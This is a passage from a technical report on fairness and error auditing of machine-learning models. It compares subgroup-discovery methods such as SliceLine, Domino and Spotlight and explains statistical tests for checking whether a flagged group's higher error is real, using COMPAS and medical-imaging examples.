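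Slice Finder's stopping rule can hide worse groups. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis) introduced DivExplorer, a tool that instead reports every rule covering at least a chosen share of the sample. For each rule, it computes the divergence, which is the group's error rate minus the overall rate. On COMPAS, the false-positive rates were as follows.

| Group | False-positive rate |
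|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.8% |
| African-American men | 15.0% |
| African-American men, more than three prior offences | 26.7% |
| The same, aged 25 to 45 | 30.8% |
| African-American men, no prior offences | 9.7% |

A search that stopped at African-American men would have missed a group with twice their false-positive rate. It would also have missed that men with no prior offences had a rate close to the average. To see which condition contributes most, Pastor and colleagues measure how much adding each condition changes the false-positive rate, averaged over all the orders in which the conditions could be added. In the 30.8% group, prior offences contributed most, race came second and sex contributed little.

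Zhang and Neill found no significant racial bias in the same data, but they were testing whether predicted rates match observed ones. Menghani and colleagues give an example in which a model passes that test but has very different false-positive rates across groups. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in another has a 49% chance, and the model predicts these probabilities exactly. With a threshold of 50%, the false-positive rate is 100% in the first group and zero in the second. Menghani and colleagues also adapt bias scan to false positives by keeping only people with label 0 and comparing each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.

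### Skipping rules without missing any

Adding a condition to a rule never makes its group larger. If the auditor wants groups of at least 50 people and only 40 applicants are renters in the South area, the search can skip every longer rule that includes those two conditions. DivExplorer skips rules this way and typically finishes in seconds.

SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also uses the errors. Suppose a group of 60 people contains three errors. Any narrower group of at least 50 has an error rate of at most 3/50 = 6%, so if the overall rate is 12%, the search can skip them all. SliceLine ranks the remaining groups by

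score = α(e_S/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1),

where e_S and e are the average errors in the group and in the whole sample, |S| and n are their sizes, and α (a weight here, not the tolerance of multiaccuracy) sets how much error counts relative to size. With α = 0.95, a group with 10% of the sample scores above zero if its error is about 1.5 times the average. A 5% group needs more than double the average, and a 1% group more than 6.2 times.

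The auditor has to set α above 0.5. At 0.5 or below, no group can score above zero, because its total error would have to exceed that of the whole sample. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as a default in their algorithm but use 0.95 in their main experiments.

On a census dataset of 32,561 people, SliceLine never took more than 68 seconds. On 192 million advertising records, it searched rules of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines, partly because it ignored groups smaller than 1% of the sample, or about 1.9 million records. On three other datasets, two of them with many correlated columns, the researchers had to limit rules to three or four conditions.

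SliceLine requires nonnegative errors, so it cannot search signed residuals directly. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) extends divergence to any numerical outcome. With the residual as the outcome, a group's divergence is its average residual minus the overall average.

### Recent uses and a faster approximation

SliceLine is available as a free Python package, *Sliceline* on PyPI, which takes only a table of features and a list of errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the method to image models, using recorded descriptions such as gender and how much of the subject is hidden.

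Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, ran SliceLine on a language model's answers to two public benchmarks. On one, the model was wrong 44% of the time, and SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57%. On the other, the overall error rate was 51%, and the groups' rates were 85% to 93%. The researchers then tested individual properties of the questions and found no difference in error rate that stood out from chance. The benchmarks had only 150 and 115 questions, so these tests would usually have missed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points, and the groups may be real or due to chance.

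Divisi, a tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, makes the search practical for wide tables by not checking every rule. It picks 100 rows at random and considers only rules that at least one of them satisfies. The chance that none of the 100 rows belongs to a given group is 0.6% if the group makes up 5% of the sample and 37% if it makes up 1%. The auditor can make such a miss less likely by drawing the rows from the model's errors. For each row, Divisi keeps the 50 best one-condition rules, tries adding a second condition to each, and repeats the process for a third.

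On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to 100 times as fast as a full lattice search, and a search modelled on DivExplorer ran out of memory.

### Rules compared with trees and ridge regression

A decision tree also produces rules, but it divides people into groups that cannot overlap. After splitting on marriage, it can find a problem among renters only by checking married and unmarried renters separately. On the census data, Chung and colleagues found that the tree and the lattice search both identified married people as their first slice. All five of the lattice search's slices had one condition each, while the tree's next four rules had at least four conditions each, and two of them covered groups of seven and five people.

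A full search also finds errors that cancel out when each feature is examined separately, as in the earlier example of race and gender, because it scores every pair of conditions even if neither looks suspicious alone. Pastor and colleagues planted errors in 50,000 artificial records wherever three particular yes/no features out of ten had the same value. Analyzing all the combinations identified the three features, although none stood out by itself. Ridge regression and trees can both miss such patterns.

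In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) compared an extension of bias scan with the auditors of Kearns et al. and Kim et al. They reported that their extension detected planted biases substantially better. However, it requires the sensitive attribute, and they planted the biases in groups that a bias scan rule can describe exactly.

The auditor must divide numerical features into bands before searching for rules, whereas fitting a tree sets the cut-offs automatically. If the errors are concentrated among people aged 23 to 28, the bands "under 25" and "25 to 34" each mix some of those people with others who have fewer errors. Narrower bands help because, when a band is split, at least one part has a divergence as large as the whole band's, but that part may fall below the minimum size.

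Short rules do worst when many features each contribute a little. Suppose 20 independent yes/no features are evenly split, and each raises or lowers a person's expected residual by 0.01. A rule with three conditions can find an eighth of the population with an average residual of 0.03. The group's share times its average residual is then 0.004. No rule of any length exceeds 0.005 on this measure, so an audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would flag none of them. A linear auditing model adds up all 20 features. The 41% of people for whom it predicts a positive residual have an average residual of 0.043, so the same measure is 0.018, which exceeds the tolerance. An unrecorded attribute may well show up as small effects across many features, as age did in Bingham and colleagues' census test.

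## Searching images and text, which have no ready-made columns

Rule searches need columns such as age or area. The numbers in an image's representation mean little individually, so nobody could tell from a rule such as "number 37 is above 0.2" who is in the group. Slice discovery instead looks for examples that lie close together in the representation and that the classifier often gets wrong. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a group whose average loss exceeds the population's by a set margin and that is as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it.

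It is hard to find groups that are both coherent and high in error. The examples with the highest loss often have nothing in common, while ordinary clustering produces coherent groups that the classifier may handle well.

### Domino's mixture model

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) combined the two requirements in a single model. For photographs, it used representations from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar representations.

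Domino assumes that each example comes from one of 25 clusters. Cluster j has a share of the examples, P(j), and its own distributions of representations z, labels y and predictions ŷ. The representations follow a bell curve around the cluster's centre. Fitting the model means finding the clusters that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ|j) · P(yᵢ|j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ|j)^γ.

The fitting algorithm computes how likely each example is to belong to each cluster, re-estimates every cluster from its likely members, and repeats both steps.

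The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the representation. Suppose a photograph has label 1 and prediction 0. In cluster A, 80% of labels are 1 and 80% of predictions are 0, and in cluster B both figures are 50%. The photograph's label and prediction are then 0.64/0.25 = 2.56 times as likely under A as under B. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, this ratio becomes 2.56^10, or about 12,000, so the photograph can join A even if its representation is thousands of times more likely under B. They advise lowering γ if the clusters look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

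Each cluster starts with examples from one cell of the confusion matrix (the table of labels against predictions), such as the false negatives. When the researchers started from the representations alone, the clusters mixed false positives with true positives.

Domino then returns the clusters where the distributions of labels and predictions differ most. For a yes/no classifier, this difference is twice the absolute value of the average residual, so false positives and false negatives within a cluster would cancel. Starting from single cells makes such mixed clusters less likely.

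Cluster membership depends partly on the label and prediction, so a high error rate within a cluster is weak evidence of systematic error. A cluster made up only of false negatives has an error rate of 100% even if the classifier's errors are random. The auditor has to identify what the members share and then compute the error rate for everyone with that trait, including the people the classifier got right.

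Domino suggests a description for each cluster. It takes the cluster's average representation, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and returns whichever of thousands of candidate phrases is closest to the result.

### Precision@10 and Domino's results

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak group. Some of the weak groups they created were rare in the training data, some had wrong labels, and some broke a correlation that the classifier had learned to rely on. An example of the last kind is a collapsed lung without the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. The researchers kept a classifier only if its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower in the weak group.

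Their measure, Precision@10, takes the ten examples that belong most strongly to each discovered cluster and counts how many are in the known group. The best cluster supplies the score:

Precision@10 = max over clusters j of |top ten of j ∩ known group| / 10.

If seven of the top ten X-rays in the best cluster show collapsed lungs without drains, the score for that group is 0.7. With several known groups, the result is the average of their scores.

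Domino identified 36% of the weak groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. On photographs, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

For photographs and real trained classifiers, CLIP's representation did no better than that of BiT, a general-purpose image network, but both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own last layer. This supports Kim and colleagues' suggestion, from their autoencoder comparison, that a classifier discards information an auditor needs. The gap was much smaller for broken correlations, presumably because a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them.

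The researchers also gave several grouping methods the same CLIP representations. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, Domino scored 0.639, about twice the score of the next best method. The methods it beat included Kim and colleagues' ridge regression. That regression predicts residuals and does not try to separate different failing groups, so its lower score does not mean it detects less error.

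Sorting the photographs into the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino for broken correlations. For example, if a classifier relies on chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so looking through the false negatives is enough to reveal the pattern.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

Two earlier methods search the classifier's internal representation, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use them in their original form. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, GEORGE. It clusters the examples of each class separately, mainly by similarity, and then checks the classifier's accuracy in each cluster. Unlike Domino, it does not model the predictions directly.

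Clustering within a class has a theoretical advantage. All the examples have the same label, and the classifier computes its prediction from the representation, so subgroups with different error rates must have different representations. In the terms used earlier, the hidden part of the error is zero once the label is fixed. The clustering algorithm may still fail to separate those subgroups.

Sohoni and colleagues compared the lowest accuracy in any cluster with the lowest accuracy in any labelled subgroup. GEORGE was not given the subgroup labels. The figures are percentages.

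| Task | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst true subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land or water bird | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | 95.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Digits: below 5 or not, few 8s | 98.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |

In Waterbirds, 95% of birds appear against the matching background, and classifiers do badly on the rest. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 6% of the blond people are men. The clusters showed that there was a problem in both datasets, but understated how badly the classifier did on the worst group.

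They were also poor at showing who was affected. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its members. With BiT's representations, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster, but it contained only 68% of them. BiT did not help on the other datasets, so neither kind of representation is always better.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one high-loss region at a time instead of dividing up the whole dataset. An example with representation x gets the weight

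k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and τ sets how narrow it is. The method moves the centre and changes the width to maximise the weighted average loss. The total weight must stay above a minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images, since otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst example. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and starts again.

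The researchers applied this to a classifier of perceived gender, using the FairFace collection of about 100,000 faces. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Race and age labels, which the search had not used, confirmed the demographic patterns. Nobody had planted the errors, so this is a good example of the audits this report describes. GEORGE also clustered these faces, but the faces within each cluster had little in common beyond the gender label.

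Because Spotlight uses the loss, a region can contain both false positives and false negatives. D'Eon and colleagues describe their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering benchmark as more ambiguous.

### Text

d'Eon and colleagues also searched 20,000 Amazon reviews for errors by a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. Reading the reviews in each region did not make the pattern obvious, so they looked for words that were unusually common there. The first region turned out to contain Spanish reviews, which the model, trained on English, consistently labelled negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were mostly ones whose star rating contradicted the text. Sorting by loss would therefore have led an auditor to bad labels and missed the Spanish speakers.

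There is less evidence for text than for images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino have mainly addressed image classification and a few narrow language tasks, and that "incorrect" is much harder to define for generated text. *CASPER* (2026) describes EDisa, which adapts Domino to text classifiers. EDisa replaces the label and prediction categories with two continuous quantities, the distance between label and prediction and the model's confidence. It works only with classification datasets and models that encode text without generating it.

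Another option is to ask a person about a few examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using representations from the language model Llama 3.1. The algorithm repeatedly picks a comment whose group membership is uncertain and asks an annotator whether it belongs. A few hundred answers were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement, were harder to recognise, probably because the comments in them share fewer words. The method can start only once someone suspects a particular group.

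### Letting a model propose the columns

Clusters can be hard to interpret even with automatic descriptions. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites generated phrases such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". HiBug2 therefore describes the images before searching for errors.

It uses a version of GPT that accepts images. The model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images and partly by suggesting what might make two classes hard to tell apart. It then lists possible values for each attribute, such as "bright", "dim" or "backlit" for "lighting", and assigns each image one value per attribute. These attributes serve as columns, so the auditor can search the images with short rules, as in a table.

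HiBug2 runs a lattice search like those described earlier, with a minimum group size of ten images. It also removes a longer rule if the classifier does better on that rule's group than on a broader one. Chen and colleagues report that the search was 510 times faster than checking every combination, and that it found about 500 failing groups for CLIP. With such a low minimum, some of these groups will have high error rates by chance. If the true error rate is 20%, a group of ten images has a 3.3% chance of containing at least five errors.

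Separate attributes cannot easily express relationships, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use whole sentences instead. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, some from general knowledge and some from captions of the images. A vision-language model then judges how well each object fits a condition. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

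c = e^{z(yes)} / (e^{z(yes)} + e^{z(no)}),

where z is the model's raw score for each word. GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more common as c rises.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It takes only the misclassified images, changes each concept in turn to see how much the label prediction moves, and clusters the images by their scores on the most influential concepts. In one cluster, the model had mistaken land birds for water birds partly because it got their size wrong. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds.

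These explanations come from the model's own calculation, whereas Domino's come from a separate model. However, CB-SLICE needs concept labels and this special type of model, which an auditor would first have to build on top of an ordinary classifier.

### Comparing old and new methods

Konforti and colleagues compared Precision@10 on four datasets. The figures below are for concept bottleneck models whose two stages they trained one after the other.

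| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

GEORGE, the oldest of these methods, matched CB-SLICE on MetaShift, where the failing groups were cats outdoors and dogs indoors. CB-SLICE had a large lead elsewhere, partly because its concept labels included the attributes that defined the failing groups. These were the background in Waterbirds, and blond hair and heavy make-up in CelebA. An auditor who lacks the sensitive attribute would not have the equivalent label.

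A cluster's top ten examples can also be unrepresentative of the rest. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.72, but only 17% of all the examples in the matching clusters belonged to the known groups, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

Zhang and colleagues obtained quite different results for Domino when they tested GH-ESD. Domino and FACTS, a 2023 method that strengthens a model's reliance on correlations before clustering, both scored 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, while GH-ESD scored 1.00 on both datasets. Older methods therefore still work well on simple correlations between two attributes. The three methods differed more on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings, where Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27, FACTS 0.56 to 0.62 and GH-ESD 0.64 to 0.69.

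Domino's score on Waterbirds depends heavily on the set-up, with reported values of 0.72 and 1.00. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare, because the official validation set lacks the training set's correlation between bird and background. They also chose the number of clusters automatically. Either choice could have made the groups harder to find.

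For object detection, Zhang and colleagues created their own benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 images. Experts defined 21 kinds of failure by studying the mistakes of four detectors. Annotators then matched mistakes to these kinds, which took 1,500 hours, including work on a segmentation task. GH-ESD scored 0.73, HiBug2 0.63 and an adapted version of FACTS 0.28. GH-ESD scored 0.62 when it used only conditions from general knowledge and 0.21 when it used only those from captions, so most of its success came from failures that a language model could anticipate without seeing the data.

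### Benchmarks with known answers

All these scores measure how well a method recovers a failure that researchers planted or labelled beforehand. They don't measure how often it would find a group nobody had thought of, which is the purpose of the audit. Konforti and colleagues could judge clusters outside the known groups only by looking at examples. In GESD, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer, so the benchmark contains none of the miscellaneous errors that would complicate a real search.

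Precision@10 also ignores false alarms, because it counts only the cluster that best matches each known group. In the GESD comparison, HiBug2 returned 3,666 groups and GH-ESD returned 102. A language model judged 36% of HiBug2's groups and 74% of GH-ESD's to be related to a known failure. The same model wrote GH-ESD's conditions, which may have biased the judgements in GH-ESD's favour, but an auditor would still rather investigate 102 groups than 3,666.

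Choosing the best cluster after seeing the answer can make even random groups look good. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to combine chest X-rays with doctors' reports and technical metadata in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*. They planted three kinds of failure, formed up to five clusters and reported the best one. For comparison, they gave the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. The last row below, calculated from that share, gives the expected score of the best of five random groups of ten misclassified images.

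| Information used | Correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All misclassified images | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Best of five random groups | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The method beats the random groups only for the rare group. The comparison is rough, since Domino's clusters can also contain correctly classified images, but it means the other two columns are not good evidence of discovery. Even the score of 0.91 was easier to achieve because the rare group consisted of side-view X-rays and the metadata recorded the view.

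### Predicting the missing attributes from medical images

An auditor who already knows which attributes matter can try to predict them from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, do this with a method called CAPRA. Separate models predict attributes such as the patient's age band, sex or the quality of the image. A small set of patients with recorded attributes then serves to correct the predicted probabilities:

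q = (1 − λ)p + λm.

Here p is the model's probability for a category after a correction for overconfidence. Among labelled patients with the same predicted category, m is the share who belong to the category that p refers to, and λ sets the balance between p and m. Suppose p is 0.85 for "over 65", but only 75% of the labelled patients the model placed in that group are over 65. With λ = 0.5, the probability becomes 0.80. The researchers fit and check this correction on different patients.

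CAPRA uses the probabilities to estimate the classifier's error for each group, such as an age band or sex. It can also pass them to a robust learner, a training method designed to improve results for the worst-served group. Li and colleagues tested five such learners on retinal photographs, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. With CAPRA, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, rose in 11. The table shows percentages without and with CAPRA for two of the learners. DPE combines several varied classifiers, and DFR retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data.

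| Learner and images | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPE, retina | 84.6 → 86.0 | 66.9 → 79.0 |
| DPE, skin | 71.9 → 74.5 | 39.1 → 49.4 |
| DPE, chest | 84.6 → 85.8 | 69.6 → 71.5 |
| DFR, retina | 72.9 → 74.3 | 65.7 → 70.4 |
| DFR, skin | 68.7 → 69.0 | 26.8 → 28.0 |
| DFR, chest | 89.5 → 81.0 | 77.7 → 74.5 |

On chest X-rays, DFR without CAPRA performed best of all combinations, and adding CAPRA made it worse on both measures. Li and colleagues suggest that DFR had already captured most of the relevant group structure, so CAPRA had little to add. That would explain a small improvement, but not a loss of 8.5 points. A hospital would need to test the combination on its own patients before adopting it.

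Auditors need to know the size of the disparity as well as the benefit to training. On retinal photographs, the gap was 4.9 percentage points between groups based on recorded metadata and 19.0 between CAPRA's groups. The corresponding gaps were 6.3 and 22.5 on chest X-rays, and 33.4 and 10.8 on skin lesions. Using CAPRA's groups would therefore overstate the disparity in the first two datasets and understate it by about two thirds in the third. The groups can suggest where to look, but auditors should measure the gap on patients whose attributes are known.

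## Checking that a found group is real

Every search ranks groups by how badly the model seems to do on them, so some group always comes first, even when the model's true error rate is the same for every group. The auditor has to find out whether the model really does worse on the top group or only appears to because of an unlucky sample.

### The worst of many groups

Suppose a yes/no classifier has a true error rate of 20% in every group, and the lender's auditor divides 2,500 loans into 50 groups of 50. Each group should contain about 10 errors, but the count varies by chance. Any particular group has a 1.44% chance of containing 17 or more errors, which is an observed error rate of at least 34%. The chance that at least one of the 50 groups has that many is 1 − 0.9856^50, or about 52%, even though the true error rate is the same in all of them.

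If the auditor draws another 50 people from that group, the expected number of errors is still 10. The auditor picked the group because its first sample happened to contain more errors than expected, and the new sample isn't selected that way. Selection also exaggerates real gaps, because a group with a real gap is more likely to rank first when its sample also happens to contain extra errors.

Repantis and colleagues saw this in their audit of a language model. They picked one property from 34 candidates, the density of names and similar phrases in a question's text. The model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower for questions dense in these phrases on one half of a benchmark, but the difference was 5 points on the other half.

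Measures that summarise the gaps across all groups have the same fault. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups. If people are spread evenly across the groups, a model will seem more unequal by language than by age even when the true variation is identical, because each language group is smaller and its error rate noisier. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) corrects one such measure, the variance of the groups' error rates, by subtracting the average squared standard error. In the example of 50 identical groups, the variance and the average squared standard error are both about 0.0032, so the corrected variance is about zero.

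### How many people a group needs

For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an error rate of 20%, the margin shrinks as n grows, as shown below.

| People in the group | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 400 | 3.9 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The balanced set of 415 test portraits that Kim and colleagues used includes about 89 dark-skinned women. Their classifier misclassified 39.8% of these women, with a margin of about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The gap is not in doubt, however. The rate for light-skinned women was 5.2%, and the difference of 34.6 points has a margin of about 11. Nor did anyone pick this group as the worst of many on these data, since Gender Shades had already singled it out, so the ordinary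 margin applies. (The error rate after correction, 12.5%, has a margin of about 7 points.)

The formula is unreliable when there are few errors. The classifier made no mistakes on about 126 light-skinned men, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a classifier with a true error rate of 2.4% would also make no mistakes on 126 people about 5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises earlier work on intersectional groups for relying on this large-sample approximation alone. For small groups, an auditor should use exact or other small-sample methods.

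As groups become narrower, the margin of error eventually exceeds the gap being measured. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this point the resolution limit. For a 10-point gap at a 20% error rate, it falls at about 61 people. In groups smaller than that, training methods that reduce every measured gap fit noise. Combining a few attributes soon produces groups this small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. The lender's 5,000 loans would average fewer than two people per group.

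Multiaccuracy weights each gap by the group's share of the population, so it tolerates larger errors in small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object to this lower standard and add that it discourages data collection. If a model has a 70-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If the organisation collects data until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the same model fails. They prefer to hold every group to the same standard and let a group's size affect only the margin.

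### Testing on examples the search never used

The simplest remedy is to measure the group's gap again on the 1,500 loans set aside earlier. Those loans did not affect which group the auditor chose, so that choice does not inflate the new measurement.

If the group makes up 5% of applicants, it has about 75 of these loans. If residuals have a typical spread of 0.42, the margin of error on the group's average residual is about 0.095. The audit would probably detect a true average of 0.15 but not one of 0.05.

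The auditor can use the set-aside loans for this check only once. If they see a disappointing result, redraw the group's boundary and test again on the same loans, the second test is not independent, because the first result on those loans influenced the new boundary.

### Shuffling the errors

A permutation test measures how large a gap chance alone can produce. The auditor leaves the groups as they are and shuffles the errors among everyone in the sample, which breaks any link between the errors and the groups. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a gap at least as large as the observed one.

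Taken alone, a group with 17 errors among 50 people has a p-value of about 1.4%. But if the auditor chose it as the worst of 50 groups, it should be compared with the worst group in each shuffle, and about half the shuffles contain one at least as bad. Statisticians call this a max-T test. It also allows for overlap between groups, since each shuffle changes all of them together. Zhang and Neill's simulations for bias scan follow the same reasoning. An auditor who found the group with a trained model needs to rerun the training on every shuffle.

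Shuffling assumes that, if nothing is wrong, errors are equally likely for everyone. This assumption fails when some people's outcomes are harder to predict, and the test may then flag a group whose scores are good. Shuffling residuals only among people with similar scores removes much of this problem.

### Correcting for the number of tests

An auditor with a p-value for each group can instead apply a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of groups, so 5% becomes 0.1% for 50 groups. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. If the overall error rate is 20%, a group of 50 people would need at least 20 errors, a rate of 40%, to meet the stricter cut-off.

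The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and reports the first k groups. With 50 groups and a limit of 10%, the cut-offs are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, and all the others are above their cut-offs, the auditor reports three groups, while Bonferroni at the same 10% level would report one.

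For both methods, the number of tests has to include every group the search examined, not only those on the final list. This is another reason to test on separate data, where the auditor needs to count only the groups carried over.

### Certifying and flagging

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) say that an audit flags a group if it concludes that the group's disparity exceeds a tolerance, and certifies the group if it concludes that the disparity is acceptably small. The disparity is the group's average on some measure minus a target, such as the average for everyone. If the measure is the residual and the target is zero, the disparity is the group's average residual.

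A small group may provide too little data to show whether a model meets a fairness standard. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes the reverse. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy, and the classifier is correct for 30 to 39 of a group's 50 members. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it on the same data. With 1,000 members, they disagree only if measured accuracy is between 67.6% and 72.3%.

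Cherian and Candès regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag. They therefore require that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all certificates are correct, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate.

To certify a group's disparity, the auditor uses the bootstrap to compute bounds that hold for every group at once. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, recalculates every group's disparity, and records the largest difference between the new and original disparities across all the groups. After repeating this, for example, 500 times, the auditor uses the 90th percentile of those largest differences as the margin for the bounds. Because the bounds cover every group in the class, the auditor may look at the results before deciding which group to discuss.

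### Why small groups need rescaling

Tiny groups make this simple form of the method fail. The disparity of a group of five people can change by 40 points from one resample to the next, so such groups nearly always produce the largest difference. Every group, even a large one, would then get the same enormous margin as the tiny ones.

Multiplying each difference by the square of the group's share of the sample keeps tiny groups from dominating, but the auditor must then divide by the same factor to recover each group's margin. As a result, a group with 10% of the sample gets a margin 25 times as wide as a group with 50%, although its sampling error is only about √5, or 2.2, times as large.

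Cherian and Candès therefore also divide each difference by a scale factor, roughly the group's share to the power 3/2 times the typical spread of the measure. The final margin is then proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, as it should be. Below a minimum share, such as 1%, they hold the scale factor constant, because a handful of cases is too few to estimate the spread reliably. A group with half the minimum share gets a margin four times as wide as one at the minimum.

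The test used artificial data in which a regression model's errors grew steadily along one feature. The groups were intervals of that feature, and the aim was to certify those with a mean squared error below 0.5. Coverage is the share of 200 trials in which all the bounds held, and should be 90%.

| Sample size | Coverage, unscaled | Coverage, rescaled | Qualifying groups certified, unscaled | Qualifying groups certified, rescaled |
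|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling about doubled the number of certificates at the largest sample size but slightly widened the bounds for the biggest groups. With a few hundred examples, both versions failed more often than their guarantees allow, so an auditor with a small sample should treat a 90% guarantee as closer to 85%.

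The approach also works for smooth, kernel-based weights, like those in kernel multiaccuracy. Each bootstrap step then reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Rescaling is too slow in this case, so the bounds for small groups stay wide.

### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès applied flagging to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They report that the method flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every group aged under 25. The excess false positives therefore affected young defendants in general, and an auditor who knew defendants' ages but not their race could have detected much of the excess.

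Zhang and Neill found that COMPAS scores were too low on average for men under 25, so raising those scores to match outcomes would further increase the group's false positives.

The results differ again on the measure that the makers of COMPAS preferred, the share of defendants marked high-risk who reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants. They also flagged three groups for whom it was at least five points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so these may be one finding.

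Their proof that the false discovery rate stays within its limit covers groups that don't overlap, and overlapping groups if the measure is yes/no. It doesn't cover signed residuals in overlapping groups, although they expect the limit to hold there too. For groups found by a search, they recommend splitting the data, fitting a regression tree to one part and testing its final cells on the other. These cells never overlap, so an auditor can also use signed residuals with this method.

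### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a formula. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 17 of a group's 50 members, and the auditor wants to know whether the true error rate could be 20%. Each person starts with a weight of 1/50. The method finds the weights closest to equal for which the 17 errors carry exactly 20% of the total, and computes

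−2 Σ log(50 wᵢ) = 5.3.

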